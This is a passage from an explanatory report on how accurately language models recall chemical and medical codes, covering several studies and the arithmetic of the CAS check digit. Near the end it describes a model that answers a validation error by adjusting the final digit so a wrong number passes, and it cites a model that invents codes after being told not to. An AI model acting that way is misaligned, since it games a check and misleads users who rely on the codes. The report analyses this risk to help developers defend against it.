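| Protein name to gene symbol | 73.7% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 22.8% | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

The cell-component results fit the memorisation account well. The model learned most of the identifiers it practised and became slightly worse on the others. Learning that the identifier for the nucleus is GO:0005634 doesn't help it recall the identifier for another part of the cell.

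Training improved the model's accuracy on gene symbols even for pairs outside the training set. When the model had to supply the symbol, 7.0% of these pairs became correct and 4.6% became wrong, a net gain of 2.4 percentage points. In the opposite direction, the net gain was 7.9 points. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the improvement to the symbols being readable. As evidence, they report that the model's internal representation of a protein name was more similar to that of its own symbol than to those of other symbols, with average similarities of 0.54 and 0.48. They found no such difference for the arbitrary identifiers.

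Gene symbols are more readable than the other identifiers, but they also appear in papers far more often, so the model had probably seen many of the "new" pairs during its original training. Fine-tuning may only have made those pairs easier to recall. The researchers sampled common and rare identifiers within each vocabulary but didn't match frequency across vocabularies, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of readability and frequency.

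The phenotype results also suggest that repetition alone is not always enough for a model to learn a pair. After a hundred repetitions, the model had learned 77% of the cell-component identifiers but only 2.5% of the phenotype identifiers, although both are arbitrary. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works best on facts the model has already partly learned. The phenotype identifiers were so rare in the original training text that the model had learned little about them before fine-tuning.

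Larger models did better without any fine-tuning. GPT-4o gave the correct gene symbol for 95.3% of proteins, and the correct identifier for 35.6% of cell-component terms and 8.8% of phenotype terms. The cell-component figure is twice what Hier and colleagues reported, probably because the later study used only 1,839 terms, which is close to the number of annotated terms in the full list.

Models were also worse at going from an identifier to its term than from a term to its identifier. GPT-4o's accuracy was lower in the identifier-to-term direction for both cell components (18.4% versus 35.6%) and phenotypes (0.2% versus 8.8%). The researchers suggest that this is because papers usually print the name before the identifier, so the training data has fewer examples of the reverse order. If the same is true of CAS numbers, asking a model which substance a number belongs to is a poor check on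 a number it has just written.

### Does frequency matter?

One study found almost no effect of frequency. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three newer models to assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. They estimated how common each medical concept was from 100,000 such summaries and compared this with how often the models invented a code for it. The correlation was −0.04, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would mean none. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation.

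The results of Born and colleagues are compatible with those of Hier and colleagues because the two studies count different things. Hier and colleagues counted how often papers print an identifier, while Born and colleagues counted how often a concept occurs in clinical notes, where doctors normally write the words without the code. The phrases that most often led to invented codes included WBC, MCH and MCV, abbreviations from routine blood tests. A model could be trained on thousands of notes containing "WBC" without learning anything about its SNOMED CT code. Hospital notes are also confidential, so few are likely to be in the training text.

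Pericharla and colleagues recorded how often 200 cell-component terms and their identifiers appeared in PubMed Central. Identifiers that the model linked correctly to their terms appeared 24.9 times on average, compared with 14.7 for those it got wrong. The terms themselves appeared about equally often, averaging 7,034 times for the correct answers and 7,603 for the wrong ones. A few very common terms dominate these averages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a model doesn't necessarily learn a term's identifier just because the term is common.

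The two studies also define errors differently. Born and colleagues counted codes that were missing from the current US edition of SNOMED CT, whereas Hier and colleagues counted every wrong answer. If a model gives a rare concept a real code that belongs to something else, its accuracy falls but the count of invented codes doesn't change. Born and colleagues also used a correlation that measures straight-line relationships, which can understate a real effect when a few concepts are thousands of times more common than the rest.

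Another of their findings slightly supports the exposure account. Models invented codes somewhat more often for specific concepts than for general ones (correlation 0.09). Born and colleagues think this is because general codes appear more often in training text, but they didn't test this directly by counting printed codes. Until someone does so for SNOMED CT, exposure remains a likely but unproven explanation for which codes models get right.

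### What a model can recall depends on how the user names the drug

A model that has learned a fact about a substance may fail to produce it if the user identifies the substance in another way. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* measured this with ChemIDBench, a benchmark of 896 approved drugs, each with a common name, a systematic name and a SMILES string. The researchers asked seven models the same questions using each type of identifier.

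The common name worked best for medical facts. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the largest model, named a correct use for 43.5% of the drugs when given the common name, but for only 0.9% when given the SMILES string. For questions about structure, the string worked better than the name. The same model correctly judged whether a drug contains a benzene ring 84.3% of the time from the string and 71.0% from the name.

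ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a chemistry model, correctly named 62 of the drugs tested from their SMILES strings. When asked what those 62 drugs treat, it was right 40.3% of the time from the name and 3.2% from the string. Failure to recognise the molecule therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. The model had learned to link structure to name and name to use, but it rarely combined the two links without help.

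ChemIDBench did not test CAS numbers. Its closest test was a follow-up with UniProt accession codes, the arbitrary identifiers used by a protein database, where the researchers again found that access to facts depended on the identifier. Similarly, a model could plausibly associate a CAS number with a particular name rather than with the molecule. It might then describe a compound's structure accurately but give the wrong number, or give the right number for the compound's common name but not for its systematic name.

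The researchers also showed five of the models a SMILES string with a name and asked whether the two matched. When the name belonged to a different but structurally similar molecule, the models rejected it only 17.5% to 43.1% of the time. The model with the highest rate, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, also failed to accept 34.5% of the correct names, so part of its score came from rejecting names in general. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B accepted 93.6% of the correct names and rejected 36.9% of the similar wrong ones. It rejected 84.3% when the wrong names usually belonged to molecules of a very different size.

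These models are small by current standards. The similar molecules were different drugs, and the benchmark excluded salts, hydrates and mixtures. Telling a salt from its base might be easier for models, because a SMILES string shows the salt's extra component as a separate fragment, or harder, because suppliers and doctors use the same name for both.

### Digit-level memory in newer models

Newer models can reproduce some published numbers about molecules exactly. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested 22 leading models on 12 collections of measured molecular properties. They looked for signs that a model was repeating the published value digit for digit rather than estimating it from the molecule's structure. More than half of the models repeated published values on five of the collections, but this happened only in isolated cases on the other seven.

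Busch and colleagues also ran the same experiments at a low and a high reasoning setting, which controls how much text a model generates before it answers. They detected exact repetition 89% more often at the high setting. In some cases the strongest models still recognised the data after the researchers had altered the SMILES strings.

These results make it plausible that current models recall more CAS numbers than GPT-4o did, especially with extended reasoning. But the uneven pattern across the collections suggests that the improvement depends on what the training text contained. Exact recall also matters more for identifiers than for measurements, because a slightly wrong melting point may still be useful, while a CAS number with one wrong digit no longer identifies the substance.

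### From other schemes to CAS numbers

None of the experiments by Hier, Pericharla, Born, Busch and their colleagues used CAS numbers, and neither did ChemIDBench. CAS's own documentation shows only that its numbers are arbitrary, so the rest of the explanation is an argument by analogy.

The analogy is strongest for the effect of exposure. Caffeine's CAS number appears in catalogues, encyclopaedias and safety documents, while most substances in the registry attract little attention. CAS's own free website covers less than 0.2% of the registry. Other public databases include many more substances, but probably only a small fraction of all CAS numbers appears often enough for a model to memorise. If so, models should be reliable for common chemicals and poor for obscure ones.

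Error rates measured on other vocabularies don't apply to CAS numbers. Suppliers and regulators routinely print a CAS number beside a chemical's name, but medical authors rarely print a phenotype's identifier. Models may therefore do much better on everyday chemicals than the 9% accuracy that GPT-4o and Llama achieved on phenotypes.

### Why a wrong number may belong to a neighbouring compound

The training text may partly explain mismatches. In pages like the Sigma-Aldrich and ZINC entries for metformin hydrochloride, the numbers of both the base and the salt appear near the word "metformin". If a user asks for the base's number and a model trained on such pages gives the salt's, it may have reproduced its training text correctly.

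This could be worse when one form is much better known than the others. The EU's candidate list identifies cobalt dichloride by its anhydrous number, and the monohydrate's number is probably much rarer in print. If a model has learned little about the monohydrate, the words "cobalt dichloride" in a question about it would make the model more likely to give the anhydrous number.

A small error in the digits can also produce the number of a related substance, but only where CAS happened to give the two substances similar numbers, as it did with copper sulfate and its pentahydrate. The numbers for metformin and its hydrochloride are too different for a small error to turn one into the other.

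Researchers could test the two explanations because they predict different errors. If shared names in the training text are the main cause, wrong numbers should usually belong to a better-known form of the same compound, however much the digits differ. If slips in recalling digits are the main cause, wrong numbers should differ from the right ones by a digit or two and should often belong to unrelated substances.

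## How often models give wrong codes

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often language models give wrong CAS numbers, PubChem CIDs, National Drug Codes or RxNorm identifiers from memory. The closest measurements use other identifiers, mostly medical ones. Their results vary widely, partly because researchers used two different tasks. Recall tests require the model to write the code from memory, while in selection tests it either chooses from a list of real codes or names the drug and a database supplies the code. Models do much better on selection tests, but those scores are of little use for estimating how often models would invent a code on their own.

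### Drug codes from memory

Many hospitals convert their records to a shared format, the OMOP common data model, so that researchers can combine them. OMOP gives every drug, disease and test its own arbitrary number, such as 77670 for chest pain. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a model look these numbers up. With the lookup disabled, the model was tested on 48 medication terms and got none right. Five of its numbers (10.4%) did not exist, and the other 43 (89.6%) belonged to a different concept.

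Ahn and colleagues used the same prompt with and without the lookup. Without the lookup, the model was therefore told to use a tool it didn't have, never to invent a number, and to include a number in every answer. No answer could satisfy all three instructions, and the model supplied numbers anyway. The sample was also small. With 48 terms, a model with a true accuracy of 6% would score zero about one time in twenty. The system could run on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and Ahn and colleagues don't specify which one they used for this test.

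Many of the wrong numbers belonged to real concepts, probably because OMOP's vocabulary contains millions of them and its numbers have no check digit, so a made-up number often matches one. RxNorm's own numbers may be easier for models to reproduce, since OMOP's rarely appear in print beside a drug's name.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did much better in a test reported in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked the models to design 46 studies of drug use, drug safety and disease and list the standard codes, then compared the results with the studies' existing protocols. Of 477 code comparisons, 113 matched and 364 did not. Most of the errors (268) were omissions, which is unsurprising because the models never saw the protocols. In another 62 cases, the models gave SNOMED CT or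 RxNorm identifiers where the protocol used OMOP's numbers, so the underlying concept may have been right.

Without these two groups, 147 codes remain, and 113 of them (77%) were correct. Of the other 34, 18 were real codes for something unrelated and only 5 were malformed or non-existent. The better result may be due to the choice of codes, because the prompts asked for ATC and ICD-10 (international classification of diseases) codes, which are widely published and partly readable.

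Earlier models also did poorly at recalling codes. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, all now long out of date, by asking for the US billing codes that matched descriptions of diagnoses and procedures. Chen and colleagues cite the study as showing that even the best models got fewer than half of the ICD codes right.

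### SNOMED CT codes in hospital notes

Born and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurement, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their data were 272 hospital discharge summaries with SNOMED CT labels on phrases such as "hypertension". They reserved 68 summaries, with 24,087 labelled phrases, for testing. They counted a code as non-existent if it was missing from the March 1, 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

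The models did three tasks without access to a database:

- **Phrases given:** the model received the note and a list of phrases, 50 at a time, and supplied a code for each.
- **Phrases not given:** the model found the medical phrases itself and supplied the codes.
- **Phrases and positions:** the model also had to work out where each phrase began and ended by counting characters.

| Task | Model | Non-existent, share of all codes | Non-existent, share of distinct codes | Outdated, share of distinct codes |
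|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases given | GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 4.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | 4.0% |
| Phrases not given | GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 4.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 4.3% |
| Phrases and positions | GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 4.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 42.2% | 4.3% |
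| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 55.0% | 3.6% |

Between 11% and 19% of all codes did not exist. Counting each distinct code once raises the share to between 19% and 55%, because the models repeated real codes more often than invented ones. Suppose a model writes 100 codes, using 15 real codes six times each and 10 invented codes once each. Invented codes are 10% of the total but 40% of the 25 distinct codes. The share of all codes is the better guide to how many entries in a set of records would be wrong.

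The tasks also differed in how easily a model could avoid guessing. When the researchers supplied the phrases, they required a numeric code for each one. In the other two tasks a model could skip a phrase, and in the position task the researchers also told it to write nine zeros if it was unsure. GPT-5.2 found fewer than 10% of the labelled phrases in the position task, which may partly explain its low share of distinct invented codes.

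Some of the non-existent codes came from another scheme. GPT-5.2 was told to use SNOMED CT but sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code, but also 33728-7, the LOINC code for tumour size. The Claude models more often produced numbers that only looked like SNOMED CT codes.

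All three models also gave some codes from SNOMED CT extensions, which countries and companies create for their own use. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the phrases, it used codes from two extensions, those of the UK's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare company. These codes are real, but a hospital that doesn't use the extension may be unable to interpret them.

### Most of the wrong codes exist

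The results for the supplied phrases also show how many real codes were wrong, because each phrase had a reference code. Born and colleagues report the shares of codes that were correct and that did not exist, so whatever remains must have existed but been wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, this is

100% − 45.3% correct − 13.6% non-existent = 41.1% existing but wrong.

The same subtraction for the other models gives:

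| Model | Correct | Existing but wrong | Non-existent | Non-existent, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% | 32% |

For every model, at least two-thirds of the wrong codes were real codes, including some outdated ones, which the researchers counted separately from non-existent codes. Discarding every non-existent code would therefore improve the results only modestly. Of the remaining codes, 52.4% would be correct for Claude Opus 4.6, 48.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34.8% for GPT-5.2.

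GPT-5.2 gave fewer non-existent codes than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.3% against 19.3%), but it also gave fewer correct ones, so ranking the two models only by their non-existent codes would put the less accurate one first.

### How reliable is this breakdown?

The count of non-existent codes is reliable because it depends only on the official SNOMED CT release. The split between correct and incorrect codes depends on the reference labels, and the researchers had a conflict of interest there because they work for Emtelligent, which sells a medical coding system. They used a commercial system of this kind to revise the labels, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the automatic labels as wrong or unsuitable. Where a remaining label overlapped with one from the original dataset, the new label took priority. Emtelligent's own system scored 87.8% against the revised labels. Born and colleagues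 acknowledge that the comparison favours their system, which they include only as an upper bound.

The revision could turn a reasonable answer into an error. In one note, it changed the label for "Creat" from 70901006 (creatinine measurement) to 113075003 (serum creatinine measurement), so a model that gave the original code would be marked wrong under the new labels. However, the system that produced the revised labels was trained on more than 1.1 million clinician annotations, and its labels were more consistent than the original ones.

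Exact matching counts a code as wrong even when it is close to the right one. Amazon's specialised coding system returns a ranked list of codes for each phrase. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its codes that are right with the share of labels it finds, was 22.4% when any of the top five codes could count. The score fell to 0.25% when only the top code counted, often because that code was slightly too broad or too narrow, such as "adverse reaction" instead of "adverse reaction to drug".

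The researchers also gave partial credit for codes with similar meanings, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score for overlap with the reference labels from 12.4% to 40.4% when it received the phrases. The increase exaggerates how many answers were nearly right, because even unrelated medical terms usually have some measurable similarity. It still suggests that many of the "existing but wrong" codes were for related concepts, similar to giving the CAS number of a neighbouring compound.

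In the study's tables, malformed codes make up 96% to 99% of the distinct codes that do not exist. For GPT-5.2 with the phrases supplied, for example, 38.2% of distinct codes did not exist and 36.9% were malformed. The study's conclusion wrongly describes roughly one-third of the erroneous codes as malformed, an error that matters for anyone hoping to filter out invented codes. The "one-third" probably refers to malformed codes as a share of all distinct codes, which averages 36% across the nine results without retrieval.

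The accuracy figures also don't measure drug coding, because the reference labels exclude medicines and other substances. The only evidence about drugs comes from the task in which GPT-5.2 had to find phrases and their positions. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin was among the five phrases for which the model was most likely to invent a code.

It is also unclear whether more reasoning would help. In preliminary tests, Born and colleagues found that extended reasoning lowered overall accuracy, so they allowed only brief notes before the answer. By contrast, Busch and colleagues found that models were more likely to repeat published measurements exactly at a high reasoning setting. A study of drug codes would need to test both more and less reasoning.

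### Choosing a drug code from a list

Chen and colleagues prevented invented ATC codes by having the model choose from a list at each of the classification's five levels. The model first chose one of 14 main groups, then one of the groups within it, and so on down to the full code. Each list after the first had five options on average and at most 37. Every final code was therefore real, but it could still belong to the wrong drug.

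The table shows how often each model gave the exact code when tested on the names of medicines sold in Canada and on RABBITS, a collection of brand and generic names from RxNorm.

| Model and options shown | Canadian product names | RABBITS names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, codes with their meanings | 78.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, codes with their meanings | 60.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, codes only | 40.0% | 8.4% |

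Much of the gap between the two collections comes from the product names. In the Canadian data, 43.0% of product names contained the generic name or were part of it, compared with 1.4% in RABBITS. A model can match "apo-domperidone" to domperidone from the name alone, but it can't match "Lipitor" to atorvastatin that way. Many of the errors therefore came from failing to recognise the drug rather than failing to recall its code.

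The test with codes only is closer to a test of recall, because the model has to know what each code means. On Canadian names, Llama 3.1 70B was about as good at choosing the first letter without the meanings (89.2%) as with them (87.1%), but its accuracy on the full code fell by a third without them, from 60.3% to 40.0%. This pattern is expected when only the last two digits are arbitrary.

Models can also recall the readable part fairly well without a list. *AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (Ogorek, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the first three characters of the ATC code, using 200 combinations of drug name and daily dose sampled from 12,294 in the records of a company that makes pill dispensers. The dose mattered because aspirin belongs to B01 when a low dose prevents blood clots and to N02 when a higher dose relieves pain. The researchers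 graded 87.5% of the answers as perfect, 5% as having a minor issue and 7.5% as having a major one.

GPT-4o did almost equally well at this level when it had a list. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it chose the right three characters for 87.3% of the Canadian names. The match is partly a coincidence because the two studies used different samples and grading methods, but it suggests that a list adds little for broad drug classes. A list should help more with complete seven-character codes, but neither study measured recall of those.

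For RxNorm, the best recent figures come from a system in which the model never has to produce the identifier. In Korpela, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *RxMap*, the model reads a messy entry such as "ACETAM CODEINE #3" and lists the active ingredients, acetaminophen and codeine. Ordinary software then finds the matching RxNorm number. The researchers tested the system on 22,624 distinct drug entries from a US survey of medical spending:

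- Ordinary text matching without a language model had an F1 score of 0.859.
- Adding GPT-5-nano raised the score to 0.906.
- Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it to 0.966.

These scores measure how well a model recognises a drug's ingredients, not whether it has memorised RxNorm numbers. The remaining errors resembled the mismatches in CAS numbers. Some entries had the wrong salt of a drug, and others had "vitamin D" instead of the specific form, cholecalciferol.

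Giving models a list to choose from also helps with codes other than drug codes. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), 33 models chose primary care codes from search results. Of these, 28 reached an F1 score above 0.8, and most models invented almost no codes.

### Chemical numbers and formulas

Of the identifiers tested in recent benchmarks, the UN number is the most similar to the CAS number. This four-digit number identifies hazardous goods in transport, and emergency crews read it from placards on tankers and containers. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested six models on 100 hazardous chemicals, using seven kinds of translation to or from a common name. The models had to write each answer themselves, and only exact matches counted. GPT-4o had the highest average, 68.0%, and the other models ranged from 48.7% to 67.3%.

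Only two of the seven translations involved UN numbers, one in each direction. The others used formulas, systematic names and synonyms. GPT-4o could have averaged 68% by getting about 95% of those right and every UN number wrong, so the average is a poor guide to how well it recalls UN numbers. Exact matching can also reject valid answers, because one UN number can cover several substances. The benchmark lists 1120 for tert-butyl alcohol, but that number covers butanols in general, so a model that answered with another butanol would receive no credit.

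*ChEmREF* also includes a multiple-choice exam, on which GPT-4o scored 63.9%. The exam covers topics such as workplace safety and transport rules, so comparing this score with the 68.0% doesn't show whether a list of options would help a model with UN numbers.

For newer models, the closest evidence from chemistry is about molecular formulas. Polat and colleagues sorted compounds from well known to recent by PubChem CID. Across four models, the error rate rose from 0% for the best-known compounds to 58% for the most recent ones, which included new drugs such as lenacapavir and sotorasib. These rates include only answers with a formula that the checking software could read.

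The models also differed greatly from one another:

| Model | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% |

GPT-5.5's 1% error rate on formulas may not apply to CAS numbers, because formulas should be easier: a model that knows a molecule's structure can count the atoms. The sharp rise in errors for recent compounds probably applies to both, since a new drug's CAS number has had as little time to spread through the training text as its formula.

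## What a check digit detects

The quickest way to test a CAS number without a database is to calculate its last digit from the others and check that it matches. A number that fails can't be a CAS number as written, but one that passes may still be fabricated or belong to another substance. How likely that is depends on how the error arose.

### The rule for CAS numbers

CAS publishes the rule with a worked example. Ignore the hyphens, set the check digit aside and number the payload digits from the right, so that position 1 is the digit just before the check digit. Multiply each payload digit by its position and add the results. The last digit of the sum is the check digit. Caffeine's number is 58-08-2, so its payload is 5808:

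8×1 + 0×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 8 + 0 + 24 + 20 = 52

The sum ends in 2, which matches. For a payload of n digits, where d₁ is the digit in position 1, the rule is

check digit = (1×d₁ + 2×d₂ + … + n×dₙ) mod 10

and "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. A CAS number has between four and nine payload digits.

The test uses only the last digit of the sum, so an error in the payload goes undetected exactly when it changes the sum by a multiple of ten.

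Checking software usually tests the format too. The Python library stdnum requires the first digit to be between 1 and 9, so it rejects 012770-26-2, even though the leading zero adds nothing to the sum and the check digit is correct. Software can therefore reject a number for its format even when its digits are right.

### Guesses and swapped digits

For any payload, only one of the ten possible check digits is correct. If a model invents a payload and adds an unrelated final digit, the resulting number will therefore pass the check one time in ten. This rate holds even if the model favours certain final digits, because each digit is correct for a tenth of random payloads.

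The rule does better when someone swaps two neighbouring digits. Suppose the digit a is in position i and b is in position i + 1. They contribute i×a + (i + 1)×b to the sum. After the swap they contribute i×b + (i + 1)×a, and the difference is

i×b + (i + 1)×a − i×a − (i + 1)×b = a − b.

Swapping two different adjacent digits in the payload changes the weighted sum by the difference between them. That difference is between 1 and 9, so it is never a multiple of ten, and the test catches every such swap.

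The proof doesn't cover a swap between the last payload digit and the check digit, because the check digit isn't part of the sum. Call the last payload digit a, the check digit c, and the contribution of the other positions T. In a correct number, a + T ends in c. After the swap, the number passes if c + T ends in a. Both statements are true only if 2×T is a multiple of ten, so T must end in 0 or 5. If it ends in 0, a and c are the same digit and the swap changes nothing. If it ends in 5, a and c differ by 5 and the swapped number passes.

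Methanol is an example. OEHHA's *Proposition 65 List of Carcinogens or Reproductive Toxicants* (2026), which California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment maintains, gives its CAS number as 67-56-1. With the last two digits swapped it becomes 67-51-6, and the sum still works:

1×1 + 5×2 + 7×3 + 6×4 = 56

If payloads were random, about one in nine swaps of this kind would pass.

Swapping digits two places apart changes the sum by twice their difference, so the altered number still passes if the digits differ by 5. Exchanging the 5 and the 0 in caffeine's number, 58-08-2, gives 08-58-2, which has a correct check digit and is recognizably invalid only because CAS numbers cannot start with zero.

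### A single wrong digit

If one digit other than the check digit is wrong, the sum changes by the size of the error times the digit's position. The error goes undetected only if this product is a multiple of ten.

- **Positions 1, 3, 7 and 9** share no factor with 10, so the product is never a multiple of ten and the test catches every error.
- **Positions 2, 4, 6 and 8** supply a factor of 2. An error passes if it supplies the missing 5, which happens when the digit is off by exactly 5. For each correct digit, this is one of the nine possible wrong ones.
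- **Position 5** supplies the 5, so an error passes if the digit is off by an even amount. Four of the nine possible wrong digits meet this condition.

A wrong check digit with a correct payload always fails. The number of errors that pass therefore depends on the length of the CAS number:

| Digits, including the check digit | Example | Single-digit errors with a matching check digit |
|---|---|---|
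| 5 | 58-08-2, caffeine | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| 6 | 657-24-9, metformin | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |
| 7 | 1115-70-4, metformin hydrochloride | 7 of 63 (11.1%) |
| 8 | 15663-27-1, cisplatin | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| 9 | 154229-18-2, abiraterone acetate | 8 of 81 (9.9%) |
| 10 | 1081843-15-3, a deleted number for DDT | 8 of 90 (8.9%) |

The rate more than doubles between five and six digits because only the longer numbers have a position 5. In metformin's number, position 5 is the first digit, 6, so 257-24-9, 457-24-9 and 857-24-9 also pass. The table slightly overstates the risk because it counts a few errors that produce a leading zero.

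These percentages assume that every wrong digit is equally likely. People and models may make some mistakes more often than others, such as repeating a neighbouring digit, which would change the true rate. Errors in two digits cancel each other out roughly one time in ten.

### One digit away from caffeine

Of the 45 ways to get one digit of caffeine's number wrong, only two give a matching check digit. One is 08-08-2, which has a leading zero. The other changes the 0 in position 2 to a 5, giving 58-58-2:

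8×1 + 5×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 62

The check digit is still 2. Sigma-Aldrich's *Puromycin, Dihydrochloride* lists this number for a salt of puromycin, an antibiotic that stops cells from making proteins. One wrong digit can therefore turn the number for caffeine into the number for a compound used in laboratories to kill cells, and the check digit does not detect the error.

Aspirin and the hormone estradiol form another such pair. OEHHA lists aspirin as 50-78-2 and estradiol as 50-28-2. The numbers differ only in position 2, where the digits 7 and 2 are five apart, so the sums, 42 and 32, give the same check digit. Both substances are on the Californian list, aspirin for harm to reproduction and estradiol for cancer. A company that confused the two numbers would find a real entry with the wrong hazard.

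The substances in these pairs are unrelated, and the link between their numbers is a coincidence. Looking up the number would probably expose the error, but a check-digit test doesn't use a database.

### Numbers copied whole always pass

When CAS assigns a number, it calculates the check digit from the other digits, so every number it has issued passes the check. If a model attaches one of these numbers to the wrong substance, the number always passes the check.

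A model asked for metformin might give the number of its hydrochloride, 1115-70-4. The payload is 111570:

0×1 + 7×2 + 5×3 + 1×4 + 1×5 + 1×6 = 44

The final 4 is correct whichever substance the user asked about, because the calculation uses only the digits. No check-digit scheme can therefore detect a mismatch of this kind. Outdated numbers, such as the deleted DDT number in the table, pass for the same reason.

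The check digit can catch a model that mixes up the numbers of two related compounds. Anhydrous copper(II) sulfate is 7758-98-7 and the pentahydrate is 7758-99-8. If a model combines the pentahydrate's first six digits with the anhydrous compound's check digit, it writes 7758-99-7, which fails the check.

A number can pass the check-digit test even if CAS has not assigned it, as 9999999-99-5 does. Some descriptions of the check digit therefore overstate what it shows. CAS states on its registry page that the digit serves "to verify the validity and uniqueness of the entire number". WebElements' *CAS Registry number*, a page on a periodic-table website, presents the calculation as a way to find out whether a number is "authentic", using hydrogen (1333-74-0, whose sum is 60) as its example. The help page for *CAS.checksum*, an R function, more accurately describes the test as showing that a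 number "has not been corrupted".

A check digit tests for corruption, which assumes there was a correct number to begin with. That assumption is fair when a clerk copies a number from a drum or a scanner reads one from a page. A language model writing from memory may have no correct number to corrupt, and the test is then much weaker.

Suppose a model supplies 1,000 CAS numbers from memory. Of these, 700 are correct, 200 are real numbers for the wrong substance, and 100 are invented with unrelated check digits. A check-digit test removes about 90 of the invented numbers and none of the others. The remaining 910 or so include the 700 correct numbers, the 200 mismatched ones and about 10 invented ones, so accuracy rises from 70% to about 77%.

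### Why repairing a failed number is risky

A program that finds a bad check digit could try to correct the number by changing one digit, but several different changes will usually pass the check, and the program can't determine from the check alone which is right.

Take 68-23-4. Its payload gives 3×1 + 2×2 + 8×3 + 6×4 = 55, so the check digit should be 5, and the number fails. Three single-digit changes would make it pass:

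- Changing the check digit gives 68-23-5, which OEHHA lists for norethynodrel.
- Changing the last payload digit gives 68-22-4, which OEHHA lists for norethisterone.
- Changing the second digit gives 61-23-4.

Norethynodrel and norethisterone are closely related synthetic hormones, and manufacturers have used both in contraceptive pills. If the user asked for norethisterone and the model got one payload digit wrong, recalculating the check digit would turn a number that fails the check into the valid number for norethynodrel.

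How many repairs are possible depends on the gap between the check digit in the number and the one the payload requires. The check digit and positions 1, 3, 7 and 9 each offer exactly one repair. Each even position offers two if the gap is even and none if it is odd. Position 5 offers five repairs if the gap is exactly 5 and otherwise none. A five-digit number such as 68-23-4, whose gap is odd, has three possible repairs. One with an even gap has seven. For 58-08-4, for example, they are

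58-08-2, 58-00-4, 58-18-4, 58-68-4, 52-08-4, 88-08-4 and 38-08-4.

Only the first is caffeine. A ten-digit number can have as many as thirteen repairs. These counts include only repairs to a single wrong digit, and allowing for two wrong digits or a missing one would add many more.

If the model invented the number, none of the candidates is more likely than the others to be right, and repairing the number removes the only sign that something was wrong. Programs that correct CAS numbers in chemical databases therefore need further information, such as the name, to choose between the candidates. If they can't choose, it is safer to discard the failed number and look the substance up by name.

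### When the model calculates the digit

The estimate that one invented number in ten passes assumes that the final digit is unrelated to the payload. A model can break that assumption by calculating the check digit, which for a CAS number takes at most nine small multiplications and an addition. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering can do sums of this size, and those that can run code can use existing software. The stdnum library has a function that calculates the check digit for any payload. Weidner's *CheckDigits::MXX_002* describes a Perl module that adds the check digit to a string of digits and returns the completed number.

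A function that calculates check digits adds a 5 to the payload 999999999, because nine times the sum of the positions from 1 to 9 is 405, which ends in 5. If a language model uses such a function, every payload it invents produces a well-formed number, and the share of fabricated numbers that fail the check-digit test falls from about 90% to zero.

A model may give a wrong CAS number a valid check digit without intending to deceive. Suppose a developer's program rejects CAS numbers with a bad check digit, explains the error and asks the model to try again. The easiest way to pass the check is to change the final digit, and the model then returns a number that the program accepts, with the same wrong digits before the check digit.

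Even without an explanation, retries weaken the test. If each attempt is a fresh guess with a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven attempts passes is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

If each made-up CAS number has a one in ten chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes in 22 independent attempts is about 90%. A program that keeps asking a model until a number passes will therefore usually get one, even if the model has no information about the substance. The program should limit the attempts and treat a first failure as evidence that the model can't supply the correct number.

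The calculation is still useful for testing numbers that a model has copied from a document or database. In that case the payload came from a reliable source, the likely errors are small slips, and the check digit was copied too. The testing program should check the number without changing it, because recalculating the final digit would hide a slip in the payload.

### How other schemes compare

The weakness of the CAS rule with single wrong digits comes from dividing by 10, which is 2 × 5. EC numbers avoid it. These are seven-digit identifiers that the European Commission assigned to substances for regulation in the EU. Their rule numbers the first six digits from the left, multiplies each by its position, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 11. Dexamethasone's EC number is 200-003-9:

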